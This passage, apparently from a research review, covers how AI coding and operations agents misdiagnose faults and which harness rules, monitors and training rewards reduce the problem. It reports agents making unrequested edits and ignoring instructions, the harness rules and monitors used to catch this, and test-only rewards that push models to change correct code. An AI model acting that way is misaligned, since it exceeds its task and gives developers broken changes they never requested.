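In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran six open models (ones anyone can download) 48,000 times on 300 fault cases from two cloud applications. The models had to name three possible causes in order of likelihood, but not repair anything. In the main runs, the prompt included every alert the fault had triggered. In one setup, the model also received a full map of how the system's parts depend on each other and answered in a single pass. In two others, it explored the map with tools, either deciding one step at a time (a pattern called ReAct) or writing a plan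 first.

The task was still hard when models received all the evidence at once. The best model overall, Qwen 3 32B, included the right component and type of fault among its three guesses in 36% of cases on the smaller application and 7% on the larger. When it explored step by step, the figures were 35% and 9%. Removing the alerts that came from request traces usually raised accuracy, in one case by about seven points. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models with these alerts concentrated on which services call each other and overlooked other connections, such as which machine hosts a program.

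These results are hard to explain by a shortage of evidence alone. But the alerts came from automatic detectors and were noisy, so even a perfect reasoner might not always have been able to identify the fault from them.

The researchers listed 16 reasoning failures and had GPT-5 look for them in the records of 3,073 runs. They define one, "anchoring bias", as fixing on one hypothesis prematurely and neglecting alternatives. GPT-5 was told to apply this label when a model had a chance to explore but listed fewer than two reasonable alternatives, or when it planned to check several and dropped the plan without good reason. This is closer to what physicians call premature closure than to what they call anchoring. A separate label, "failure to update belief", applies when a model keeps a claim after later evidence contradicts it.

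GPT-5 found anchoring in 24% of the ReAct runs and 18% of the runs that began with a plan. In single-pass runs the rate was under 4%, probably in part because most of those models had little opportunity to explore. Llama 3.2 and Command R+, the smallest and largest of the six models, showed anchoring and similar failures more often than the others, and the Qwen models less often, so size doesn't explain the difference. Relying on evidence too weak for the claim was far more common than anchoring, occurring in 85% of ReAct runs and 70% of planned ones.

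Runs labelled with anchoring were less likely to contain the right cause, by at least 15 percentage points, or at least 45% relative to runs without the label. The same was true of runs labelled with failing to update a belief, choosing evidence arbitrarily, or repeating earlier steps without progress. Runs labelled with weak evidence were slightly more likely to contain the right cause, but this is an artefact of the task. A model that was sure of one cause still had to supply two more, often with little evidence for them.

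The link between anchoring and error may not be causal, because faults that are hard to diagnose could produce both. GPT-5's instructions also describe the true fault as "context only", which suggests that it could see the right answer while labelling. This could have biased its labels, since Zwaan and colleagues found that hindsight strongly affects such judgements by medical experts. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labelled runs and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, but reviewers who also know the answer could share the same bias.

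### Can internal states reveal early settling?

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for a sign of early settling that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the record. Their agent, which used Llama 3.1 70B, answered 100 questions by searching for documents and reading them, and it attempted each question ten times. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers saved the hidden state at the end of each step and compared it across the ten runs of the same question. For two runs with hidden states *a* and *b*, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

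cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The score for a question is the average over every pair of runs. Mehta and Datta call a high score "representational commitment", meaning that separate runs have reached a similar internal state by that step.

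Questions with higher scores at the fourth step had runs of more similar length (the correlation between score and variation in length was −0.35). The same pattern appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions. But runs that retrieve the same documents will have similar hidden states even if the agent hasn't settled on anything. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation in length better (−0.63), and controlling for it eliminated the correlation with hidden states. That correlation was also absent on the harder half of the questions.

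The score also didn't differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between questions that the agent usually got right (0.90 on average) and those where it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.93). Mehta and Datta conclude that their measure detects stable behaviour but can't by itself show that an agent committed too soon. To show that, a researcher would have to find evidence that the agent failed to seek or use and that should have changed its course.

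One of their experiments comes closer to testing whether early commitment causes errors. At the third step, they told the agent to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. If early commitment caused many errors, accuracy should have dropped. It was 90.8%, compared with 92.3% for the ordinary agent and 90.2% when the researchers inserted neutral text of the same length. This is only weak evidence against the first explanation, because committing to a strategy differs from committing to an answer, and the agent answered most of these questions correctly anyway.

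A search experiment gives better support to the first explanation, that agents investigate too little. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), agents saw a results page with the same documents in one of two orders, with a document supporting either the wrong or the right answer first. The order had a detectable effect in nine of ten models, with shifts of 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, order had a detectable effect in only one. This result would be expected if a searching agent reads the first result and pays too little attention to the rest. But the models that received everything at once also had more text in front of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

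### Restoring a gene network without finding the fault

In a real system, nobody knows what results an agent would have got from the tests it didn't run. For *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built artificial systems in which they could calculate those results. Each system is a simulated organism with 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three outside signals, and three measurable traits. In a diseased organism, one gene is stuck at high or low activity, or one signal is stuck on. The agent knows the names of the genes and signals but not how they are connected, and it can't look this up because the names are invented.

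In each of its 31 experiments, the agent can block, increase or decrease genes, or switch on signals, and then measure the traits. It must name the faulty part and say how it is faulty before it can try a treatment, so it can't infer the fault from a treatment that succeeds.

All seven models restored healthy traits more often than they found the fault. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but scored 55% on diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also restored them all and scored 35%, while GPT-5.1 restored 40% and scored 15%. A treatment can work without a diagnosis because changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for the fault, much as a longer time limit compensated for the missing index at the online shop.

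Across all 60 organisms, at three levels of difficulty, the models that ran more experiments diagnosed better. Opus averaged 24.1 experiments and found 53% of the faults, while GPT-4o averaged 7.4 and found 7%. This fits the most obvious explanation, that agents run too few experiments, but these models differ in much more than how long they investigate, as do the coding agents that edit early and late.

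Within each model, the relationship disappeared. Sessions with more experiments than that model's median led to a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for sessions with fewer. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that too little exploration doesn't explain the failures. But agents might run more experiments on harder organisms, which would hide some of the benefit. The results from the two Claude models are stronger evidence, because those models tested every gene in every session and still missed about half or more of the faults.

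### Did the agents have the evidence?

Gogleva and colleagues simulated every possible fault under every available experiment and found that the experiments could identify the true fault in all but 7 organisms. In 14 organisms, only the true fault fitted the initial traits. In 39, other faults fitted too, but experiments could rule them out. Accuracy was nearly the same in these two groups, at 31% and 30%.

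The researchers then counted the experiments that distinguished the true fault from at least one rival. On the 43 organisms where such experiments existed, they made up 24.1% of the experiments agents ran, compared with 19.2% of experiments chosen at random. Agents therefore showed only a slight preference for informative experiments.

They met such evidence anyway. If each experiment had an independent 19.2% chance of being discriminating, ten random experiments would include at least one with a probability of

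1 − (1 − 0.192)¹⁰ ≈ 0.88

The real chances vary between organisms, but the calculation shows that a long investigation can easily produce useful evidence by luck. The agents ran at least one discriminating test before the diagnosis in 91% of sessions, and they typically ran 16 more experiments after the first such test. Yet they reached the correct diagnosis in only 30% of these sessions.

In one session, the agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fit the true fault better than a fault in G008. The agent ran another 14 experiments, blamed G008 anyway, and then restored the organism. None of its experiments on single genes before the diagnosis had separated the two explanations by the margin the researchers require. The first that did came after the agent could no longer change its answer. So the agent had evidence against its diagnosis when it made it,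 but that evidence was not decisive.

The 91% figure also overstates how often agents had enough evidence. A test counts even if it rules out only one rival, but organisms with rivals had 2.3 on average. Ruling out every rival took more than one experiment in 15 of the 39 organisms where experiments could do so. More importantly, the researchers identified the discriminating tests from the network's wiring, which the agents couldn't see. A result that is conclusive to someone with the wiring diagram may look ambiguous to an agent that doesn't know how each fault would affect the traits.

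### Where the reasoning breaks down

Gogleva and colleagues ran shorter tests, which they call probes, to locate the failure. The first gave a model two candidate faults, the result each would produce, and the result of the actual experiment. Six of the seven models chose the right candidate every time, and the seventh did so 97% of the time. They did nearly as well in the second probe, which gave the model one of the candidates as its current belief and had it decide whether to keep or change that belief. Only DeepSeek V3 had much trouble, abandoning a correct belief in about a quarter of cases.

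The models were much worse at recognising an inconclusive result. When both candidates predicted almost the same reading, the right answer was that the experiment couldn't distinguish them, but the models gave that answer only 30 to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually picked whichever prediction was slightly closer to the actual reading. An agent with this habit could treat measurement noise as support for its first idea.

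In the third probe, all seven models read the same 43 full records of real sessions, each cut off just before the diagnosis. The records had a median of 22 experiments, and nearly all came from Opus. In the first version, the models also received the two candidates and the result each candidate predicted for every experiment. The second version left out the predictions, and the third left out the candidates as well. The last column of the table shows how often each model had diagnosed the same organisms correctly from its own experiments.

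| Model | Two candidates, predictions given | Two candidates, no predictions | No candidates | Own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

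The models could find the decisive experiment in a long record when they had predictions of what each fault would do. Without the predictions, accuracy fell by 24 to 44 points, and several models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The record was the same in both versions, so the drop comes from having to work out each fault's effects. Repeating both versions with records from Qwen 3.5 produced a drop of the same size.

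This is good evidence of where the models fail but not of why. A model must infer the relevant wiring from about twenty experiments before it can predict the effect of a fault, and those experiments may not contain enough information. If they don't, the failure would partly be one of investigation, because the agent would have needed experiments that revealed the wiring. The researchers also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), which leaves little room to work through a long record. And Qwen 3.5 did better with no candidates (77%) than when it had to choose between two (53%), so the versions differ in more than the amount of help they give.

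The last two columns support the first explanation, that agents investigate too little. Five of the seven models diagnosed far more organisms from another model's record than from their own experiments. GPT-4o rose from 9% to 37% and Qwen 3.5 from 26% to 77%. The change of format could have helped, but Opus scored the same in both columns, and almost all the records it read came from Opus itself. Better evidence therefore probably accounts for much of the gain, and a model that runs only seven experiments is investigating too little.

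### Testing a suspect in both directions

Agents diagnosed 71% of the organisms correctly when they had both raised and lowered the activity of the true cause, 4% when they had changed it in only one direction, and none when they had never tested it. The order was the same for every model.

A plausible reason this would help is that a gene stuck at high activity has little room to go higher, so increasing its activity should change little, while blocking it should change a lot. The two results together provide more evidence than either alone. At the online shop, an engineer could run a similar test by adding the index to a copy of the database, then removing it, and timing the query each way.

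Gogleva and colleagues point out that the comparison doesn't prove that testing in both directions causes better diagnoses. An agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly, so the second test could merely confirm a correct suspicion. The experimental rules may also inflate the gap. Agents can switch a signal on but not off, so they can't test a stuck signal in both directions, and sessions with a stuck signal fall into the low-scoring groups whatever the agent does.

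The researchers' simple comparison program shows that two-way tests alone aren't enough for diagnosis. It blocks and boosts every gene in turn, and it has the general formula for gene activity but not the wiring. It predicted the effects of new experiments with 93% accuracy but scored only 10% on diagnosis. Its rule for naming a fault was evidently poor, and a language model might make better use of the same results. To measure the effect of two-way testing itself, researchers would have to require agents to test the same suspects both ways in some sessions and forbid it in others.

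### Why longer investigations are a poor training target

Stopping too soon explains part of the problem, especially in weaker models. It fits GPT-4o's gain from a better record, the influence of the first search result, and the cloud runs in which models considered too few causes. But it doesn't explain why the two Claude models missed some faults after testing every gene, or why models gave wrong answers even with a full map of a cloud application. In those cases, the agents more likely used their evidence badly.

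Software may be easier than the gene networks in this respect, because an agent can often use manuals and general knowledge to predict the effects of a missing index or a slow network, while agents had to learn about the invented genes from scratch. But agents make similar mistakes in running systems. In SREGym, for example, agents blamed a memory shortage for a failure caused by a wrong database password.

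Rewarding agents simply for investigating longer would encourage more steps without making them more useful, since an agent could earn the reward by printing the same log twenty times. The agents in the gene experiment already had time left after seeing evidence that could distinguish between competing explanations, and in SREGym two commands made up most of the reading. Raising reasoning effort, another way to use more computation, also brought only small gains in FixedBench and Incident-Arena.

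Working out what each candidate cause predicts, the skill found lacking in the probes, is a more promising one to train. The table of causes for the failed checkouts supplies these predictions in advance, as the easiest version of the third probe did. In a real incident, the agent has to list the causes and their predictions itself before it can tell which command is worth running.

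## How much can instructions and workflow rules prevent?

Most people who use an agent can't retrain its model, but they can change its instructions or its harness. Every command passes through the harness, so it can enforce an order of steps by blocking edits that come too early. It can't detect a bad diagnosis in the same way. Instructions are weaker than a harness because a model may not follow them. In FixedBench, telling agents they could change nothing prevented many unneeded edits, but telling them to reproduce the issue first did not.

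### A pause before the first edit

The simplest rule is a read-only phase, in which the harness blocks edits until the agent has investigated or obtained a plan. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this rule. Its software lets a coding agent read code, run commands and write scratch files, but blocks the agent's first attempt to edit the project's source code. Another model then reads the record of the investigation and writes a repair plan that names the likely cause and the code to change. The agent continues with this plan and can now edit freely. The block applies only to the agent's file editor, so it would not stop a change made through a shell command.

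The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, and wasn't especially hasty to begin with. In its recorded runs, the median first source edit came 60% of the way through. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.2% to 65.0%. The plans cost about five cents per task, and the agent itself used 5% fewer tokens.

To find out what the plan contributes, the researchers restored each of 223 failed runs to a point shortly before its first source edit. The same agent then continued under different conditions.

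| What the agent received | Failed runs it then solved (of 223) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| A request to reconsider its last reasoning step | 13 |
| A plan from its own model | 12 |
| A plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 |

Stopping to reconsider, or to write a plan with the same model, hardly helped. Most of the gain depended on which model wrote the plan. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model and might have solved many of these tasks alone, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the value of a better diagnosis than for the value of a pause.

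A poor plan can also do harm. Patel and colleagues restarted 178 successful runs in the same way. The agent failed 10 of them without a plan, 10 with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 with plans from a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They also tested SHERLOC, an existing system that diagnoses the problem in a separate pass before the repair. With the same weaker model diagnosing, SHERLOC solved 42.2% of the tasks, compared with 45.6% for the agent alone.

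### A failing test before the patch

In a reproduce-first workflow, the agent has to write a test that fails on the current code and then change the code until the test passes. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether better tests of this kind lead to better repairs. It used mini-SWE-agent, which already tries to write such a test, and replaced that step with one of three specialised test generators. The agent resolved 74 of 100 bugs with its own tests and 71, 71 and 73 with the generators' tests. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the more sophisticated tests brought no visible benefit as targets for the agent. The study had no condition without a test, so it doesn't show whether reproducing the bug is itself useful.

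Depending on the generator, 30 to 58% of the generated tests were wrong, in that they still failed after the researchers applied the developers' own repair. An agent that has to make such a test pass must write a different repair from the developers'. Wrong tests are hard to detect in ordinary work because nobody has the correct repair to check them against, and both wrong and correct tests fail on the broken code.

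A valid test can still cover too little. In one Django bug, the administration pages showed Chinese characters as escape codes. The fault affected two pieces of code, one for editable fields and one for read-only fields. The generated test checked only the editable field, so the agent repaired that code, saw the test pass and submitted a patch that left the escape codes in read-only fields.

Guo and colleagues designed SWE-Doctor to avoid both problems. It lists the behaviours the bug report asks for and writes a test for each. An agent then runs the tests in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows the values it is working with. The agent records where the fault seems to be, how the failure spreads and what it observed. The harness rejects any diagnosis submitted before the agent has collected evidence from a running program. Guided by these records, mini-SWE-agent then writes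 the patch.

Averaged over five models, SWE-Doctor resolved 75.7% of the bugs from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for mini-SWE-agent alone. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it resolved 59.4%, compared with 50.5%. The cost per bug rose from $0.23 to $0.43 on the first benchmark and from $0.52 to $0.64 on the second. In a smaller experiment on 50 bugs, removing the debugging stage lowered the success rate from 56% to 48%, a difference of only four bugs. Debugging seemed to help mainly where the generated tests were wrong, plausibly because a badly written test can still lead the agent through the faulty code. But the harness checks only that the agent has looked at a running program, and can't check whether the observation supports the agent's conclusion.

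### A test that confirms the wrong diagnosis

An agent can follow the reproduce-first rule exactly and still fix the wrong thing. In an invented example, a customer of the online shop writes, "I changed my address, but my order still went to the old one." The fault is in the address form, which saves the new address for billing but not for delivery.

The agent misreads the complaint, assuming that the customer moved after ordering and that existing orders should switch to the new address. Its test creates an order, writes a new delivery address directly into the customer's record, and checks whether the order shows that address. The test fails because the shop deliberately stores a copy of the address with each order. The agent changes the code so that every order looks up the customer's current delivery address, and the test passes. The shop's older tests also pass, because none of them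 covers this behaviour.

| Situation | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's test: an existing order takes the new address | Fails | Passes |
| The customer's case: submit the form, then place an order | Old address | Old address |
| A parcel delivered last year, after the customer's delivery address changes | Record stays correct | Record shows the wrong address |

The change from failing to passing shows that the patch altered the behaviour in the test. It is not evidence that the customer was complaining about that behaviour, because the test and the patch came from the same misreading. To check the agent's reading, one could submit the form as the customer did and then place a new order. The new order would have the new address if the agent were right, but it has the old one. Another model could write the test without seeing the agent's diagnosis, though an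 ambiguous complaint might mislead both.

A patch can pass an accurate test and still be wrong. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) studied 50 bugs at Google that automatic checkers had found and that had reliable reproduction tests. When the researchers inspected the agent's patches that passed these tests, on average only about half were correct. They suggest that a patch for a data race, in which two parts of a program interfere by using the same data at once, may add a lock that stops the interference but delays other work for too long.

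### A second model that accepts or rejects

The Google system is mainly meant to spare developers from reviewing bad patches. Before the repair agent starts, one model reads the bug report and estimates the probability that the agent will succeed. If it is below 50%, the agent doesn't try. After a repair, the system runs the relevant tests, and another model writes criteria for a correct repair and judges the patch against them.

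Cambronero and colleagues tested filters on bugs and on patches, using 174 bugs that people had reported and 20 repair attempts per bug. Without filters, 11% of attempts succeeded. Filtering the bugs raised this to 21%, and adding the strictest patch filter raised it to 53%, but developers then saw patches for only 12 of the 174 bugs. The agent had solved 47 of the bugs at least once in its 20 attempts, and the published rates imply that the bug filter alone discarded about 30 of those 47.

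This kind of abstention differs from leaving correct code alone, because every bug in the set needed a code change and each rejection left a fault for someone else to repair. The first model predicts whether the agent will succeed, without reading the code or diagnosing anything.

The model that judges patches writes its criteria after reading the original versions of the files the agent edited, so an agent that edits the wrong file also leads the judge to focus on that file. With criteria, the judge accepted 28% of wrong patches, compared with 64% when it had no criteria and read the full record of the agent's work. Even so, only about 30% of the patches it accepted were correct, and the better results above came from keeping only the ones it was most confident about.

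### Agents that keep several hypotheses

A more direct remedy for premature closure is to make the agent write down competing explanations and look for evidence on each. Samir and Rahman (2026), in *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition*, built CogniGent, which does this to locate faulty code. It selects about ten suspicious pieces of code and writes a hypothesis about how each could cause the reported bug. For each hypothesis it rates as medium or high confidence, an agent reads the code and, where necessary, follows the calls from one function to the next. Another agent compares the evidence with the hypotheses and ranks the suspicious code.

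A bug in HBase, a database system, shows why following function calls matters. Before restoring a table, HBase makes a safety copy, which it should delete afterwards. When a restoration failed and HBase successfully reverted to the safety copy, it left the copy in place. The fault was in the restoration function, which raised an error after reverting and exited before it reached the deletion. The function that deletes copies worked correctly. CogniGent ranked the restoration function first, while a plain text search ranked it 87th.

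On 591 bug reports, CogniGent improved on earlier methods by 23 to 39% in mean average precision, which is higher when the faulty code ranks nearer the top of the list. Hypothesis testing may not account for all of that gain, because the system also cleans up the reports and maps the connections between functions. It discards low-confidence hypotheses without testing them, so a wrong early estimate can still remove the real cause unless the search reaches it another way. CogniGent produces a ranked list but doesn't repair the code.

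### Monitors that interrupt a run

Some systems step in only when they detect trouble. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Meta runs alongside its coding agents. At regular intervals, a language model reads the record so far and looks for ignored instructions, unrequested changes, endless loops and repeated tool errors. If it finds one, the harness adds advice to the agent's input, such as "stop rereading this file". The check runs in the background, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it.

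After a single intervention, agents recovered in 91% of cases, meaning that the same misbehaviour didn't return within the next 15 steps and a language model judged that the agent had made progress. The final code could still be wrong. Some of these agents would have recovered without help, so a 15-day experiment on live use, in which half of the traffic had no monitor, is a better guide to the monitor's effect. In that experiment, the monitor cut token use by 5.3% and the number of times engineers had to step in by 4.2%.

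The monitor has no category for wrong diagnosis, so it would miss an agent that reads the code and follows its instructions but prepares to repair the wrong function. A monitor that reviews the agent's reasoning could do more, but would cost more. Patel and colleagues compared their single plan with an overseer that used the same strong model to review the agent's work repeatedly. The overseer scored 67.6% on SWE-bench Verified and the single plan scored 65.0%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the overseer cost about nine times as much.

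### Undoing changes, or only recommending them

On a live system, a harness can also limit the damage from a wrong diagnosis. Stratus, one of the agents in SREGym, undoes a failed attempt before it tries another. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, likens this to a rollback. In the quiet SREGym runs with the same model, Stratus restored service slightly more often than Claude Code, although it diagnosed fewer faults correctly. The two agents differ in other ways, but this result is what we would expect if undoing failed attempts helps an agent recover from wrong diagnoses without preventing them.

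To undo a failed attempt, an agent also has to notice that it failed. At the online shop, the longer time limit cleared the alert, so an agent with this mechanism would have had no reason to undo the change.

Other operations agents, such as the Amazon team's, leave the action to people. Meta's investigation agent, Diviner, has no access to known tools for changing systems. A wrong diagnosis can still mislead the people who read it, so Diviner marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved and links it to the observations behind it. Before Diviner reports, a review agent checks the cited evidence and sends unsupported claims back for another look. If time runs out, Diviner reports what remains unresolved.

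Ghosh and colleagues compared a plain Claude agent with the same model inside Diviner, using the same incidents. Diviner raised the score for finding the exact cause by 11 points, to 30%, and halved the average time. But the score for how well the claims followed from the evidence was three points lower, which is within the margin of error. The configuration Meta uses scored 11 points higher than the plain agent on this measure. The researchers tested each configuration as a whole, so the results don't show which rules caused the differences.

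### Lessons from earlier incidents

Knowledge of the particular system may matter more than the procedure. The 52% reduction in time to mitigation associated with Diviner came from Meta teams whose experts had written diagnostic guides for it. Where nobody had written such guides, the reduction was between zero and 10%. These comparisons are observational, but an experiment with another system supports the same conclusion.

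*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds a harness, OpsHarness, to Codex and Claude Code. OpsHarness surveys the target system, guides the agent through a diagnosis and produces a ranked list of causes. After engineers confirm the true cause, it compares successful and failed investigations and turns the differences into rules for later investigations. For example, one rule might be that the number of database sessions varies with load and is poor evidence by itself.

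The plain agents ranked the right cause first in 36.1% of cases, averaged over four models and two public benchmarks. The harness without learned rules raised this to 41.4%, and adding the learned rules raised it to 59.0%. A diagnosis took about as long and used about as many tokens as before. Learning the rules uses roughly 2.3 million additional tokens for each round of writing and checking, and it requires people to supply the true causes.

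OpsHarness accepts a new rule only if it helps on the incidents it came from and does no harm on a separate set. When Huang and colleagues removed this check, accuracy in the last of 12 successive groups of incidents averaged 33%, compared with 43% for a harness that learned nothing and 83% for the full system. In one case, after the agent missed several network faults, the unchecked harness adopted a rule to give more weight to network anomalies. The agent then began to blame the network for processor and memory faults it had previously diagnosed correctly.

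## What does a reward for passing tests teach?

Instructions and harness rules work around habits that a model already has. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that training tasks, which nearly always require a change, teach models the habit of editing code that needs no edit. Their FixedBench experiment varied only the prompt, but other researchers have since varied the training.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and finds that test results are the main reward for training models both to repair programs and to resolve bug reports. A reward based on test results is an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on the final result.

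### Six attempts at one bug

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for a mathematics model. The model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt earns 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and training then compares it with the rest of its group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for such pass-or-fail rewards:

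score = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of six attempts pass. The mean reward is 1/3 and the standard deviation is √(1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 0.47. The passing attempts score (1 − 0.33) ÷ 0.47 ≈ +1.41, and the other four score about −0.71. Training makes attempts like the two that passed more likely and attempts like the four that failed less likely.

An attempt that changes nothing always fails, because the code was broken at the start. It scores −0.71, the same as a rewrite that broke half the program. Some training systems guarantee that the code starts out broken. In Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, one model plants bugs in real projects and learns to repair them, and a planted bug is accepted only if it makes tests fail.

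The score also doesn't depend on how an attempt reached its result. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every token in an attempt gets the same value. A lucky guess therefore gets as much credit as a careful investigation, and scores +2.24 if it is the only success among six attempts. When all six pass, each scores zero, so a thirty-line repair scores the same as a three-line one.

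### When editing pays

Suppose a model has a patch in mind. Let *p* be the chance that the code is faulty and the patch would fix it, and assume for now that otherwise the code is sound. A working repair earns 1. Let *b* be the reward for leaving sound code alone and *c* the penalty for editing it. The expected rewards are:

editing: *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

leaving the code alone: (1 − *p*)*b*

Editing has the higher expected reward when

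*p* > (*b* + *c*) ÷ (1 + *b* + *c*)

If every training task contains a bug, the model never gains *b* or loses *c*, so both are in effect zero. Editing then has the higher expected reward at any *p* above zero. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, *p* must be above one half, and with *b* = *c* = 1, it must be above two thirds. Training pushes a model towards the behaviour that earns more, whether or not the model does this calculation.

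*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the same argument about answering questions. If "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *t*. This is the inequality with *b* = 0 and *c* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). The paper lists SWE-bench among the benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

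Adding sound programs to the training tasks would not be enough to change this. A sound program passes its tests whether the model leaves it unchanged or makes a harmless edit. Both outcomes receive a reward of 1, so *b* = 1, *c* = −1, and the threshold is still zero. Under a test-only reward, the model loses reward only when its edit breaks the program.

The calculation also left out wrong patches to faulty code. Such a patch earns nothing, but neither does abstaining, so a model that is certain the code is faulty should submit its best guess, whatever *b* and *c* are. Rewarding abstention on sound code can therefore discourage needless edits without discouraging guesses about how to fix real faults.

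### A benchmark that counts unnecessary lines

Researchers need bugs with known repairs to see how training affects edits. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), or PDB, creates them by damaging correct programs. A language model inserts, deletes or changes one line, and the benchmark keeps the bug only if the program then fails its tests. It combines up to four such bugs in one program, at least three lines apart. The main set, PDB-Single, has 5,751 of these programs. A smaller set, PDB-Wild, has 484 programs with bugs that span several lines, and some of those bugs are in files from real projects.

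PDB measures edit precision, the share of edited lines that the repair needed, and recall, the share of bugs that the model fixed. It calculates both by testing the model's repair one block at a time. In an invented example, one line of an online shop's price calculation uses the wrong comparison and another adds the tax twice. The reference repair changes those two lines. A model fixes both but also rewrites six correct lines between them.

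The software starts from the reference repair and replaces the correction to the comparison with the model's nearest block of edits. If the program passes its tests, the model has repaired that fault. The software does the same for the tax correction. It also looks for the smallest part of each block that still works, and counts those lines as needed, up to a small allowance beyond the length of the reference repair. Here recall is 2/2 and precision is 2/8, or 25%.

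Models with almost the same pass rate can differ widely in precision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex both passed the tests on about 76% of PDB-Single programs, but precision was 71.8% for Claude and 39.7% for GPT, even though both were told to make minimal edits. Letting models retry with test results and error messages raised pass rates but not precision. Precision agreed fairly well with experienced programmers' ratings of how targeted a patch was (a rank correlation of 0.72).

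### What test-only training did

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) used PDB to compare a reward based only on passing tests with one that also scores the edits. They trained three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 5,274 programs with single-line bugs, with six attempts at each program.

These programs all had bugs, but during evaluation the researchers also gave the models correct programs, with the usual prompt to fix the bugs. The no-op rate is the share of correct programs that a model leaves unchanged. As the 4B model trained on the test-only reward, its no-op rate on 200 correct programs fell from 30.8% to 20.5%. Its average edit on the training tasks also grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines after the pass rate had levelled off.

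Zhan and colleagues changed the training and the models edited more correct code, which is the evidence that FixedBench lacked. But the 4B model already edited about 69% of correct programs before they trained it, so their training mostly strengthened an existing tendency. Alibaba may have used similar rewards when it trained the model earlier.

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *QiMeng-PRepair*) had already found, using older models, that edits get larger when models are rewarded only for passing tests. They trained a 7B model this way on Verilog, a language for designing chips. Its pass rate rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of its attempts that passed without changing more than the reference repair fell from 36.7% to 8.5%.

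### Adding a reward for needed edits

PreciseCoder, the training method that Zhan and colleagues propose, combines precision and recall into one number, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The reward is two thirds the test result and one third F1. For the shop's price calculation, different attempts would earn the following.

| Attempt | Tests | Precision | Recall | F1 | Combined reward |
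|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs both faults in two lines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repairs both faults but edits eight lines | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Repairs one fault in one line | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

During training, the method standardises the test result and F1 separately within each group of attempts before adding them. With groups of six, every passing attempt outranks every failing one as long as the weight on F1 is below 2 ÷ (2 + √12), or about 0.37. F1 ranks the passing attempts against each other, and does the same for the failing ones. It also gives the model something to learn from when all six attempts pass or all six fail. In one training run, all six passed in 51% of groups and all six failed in 14%.

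The table below compares the models on 1,205 new PDB programs and 1,512 correct ones. EA-GRPO, Ke and colleagues' method, penalises large edits.

| Model and training | Tests passed | Edit precision | Lines edited | No-op rate | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| 4B, tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| 4B, EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 | 43.3% | 18.8% |
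| 4B, PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| 9B, untrained | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| 9B, tests only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
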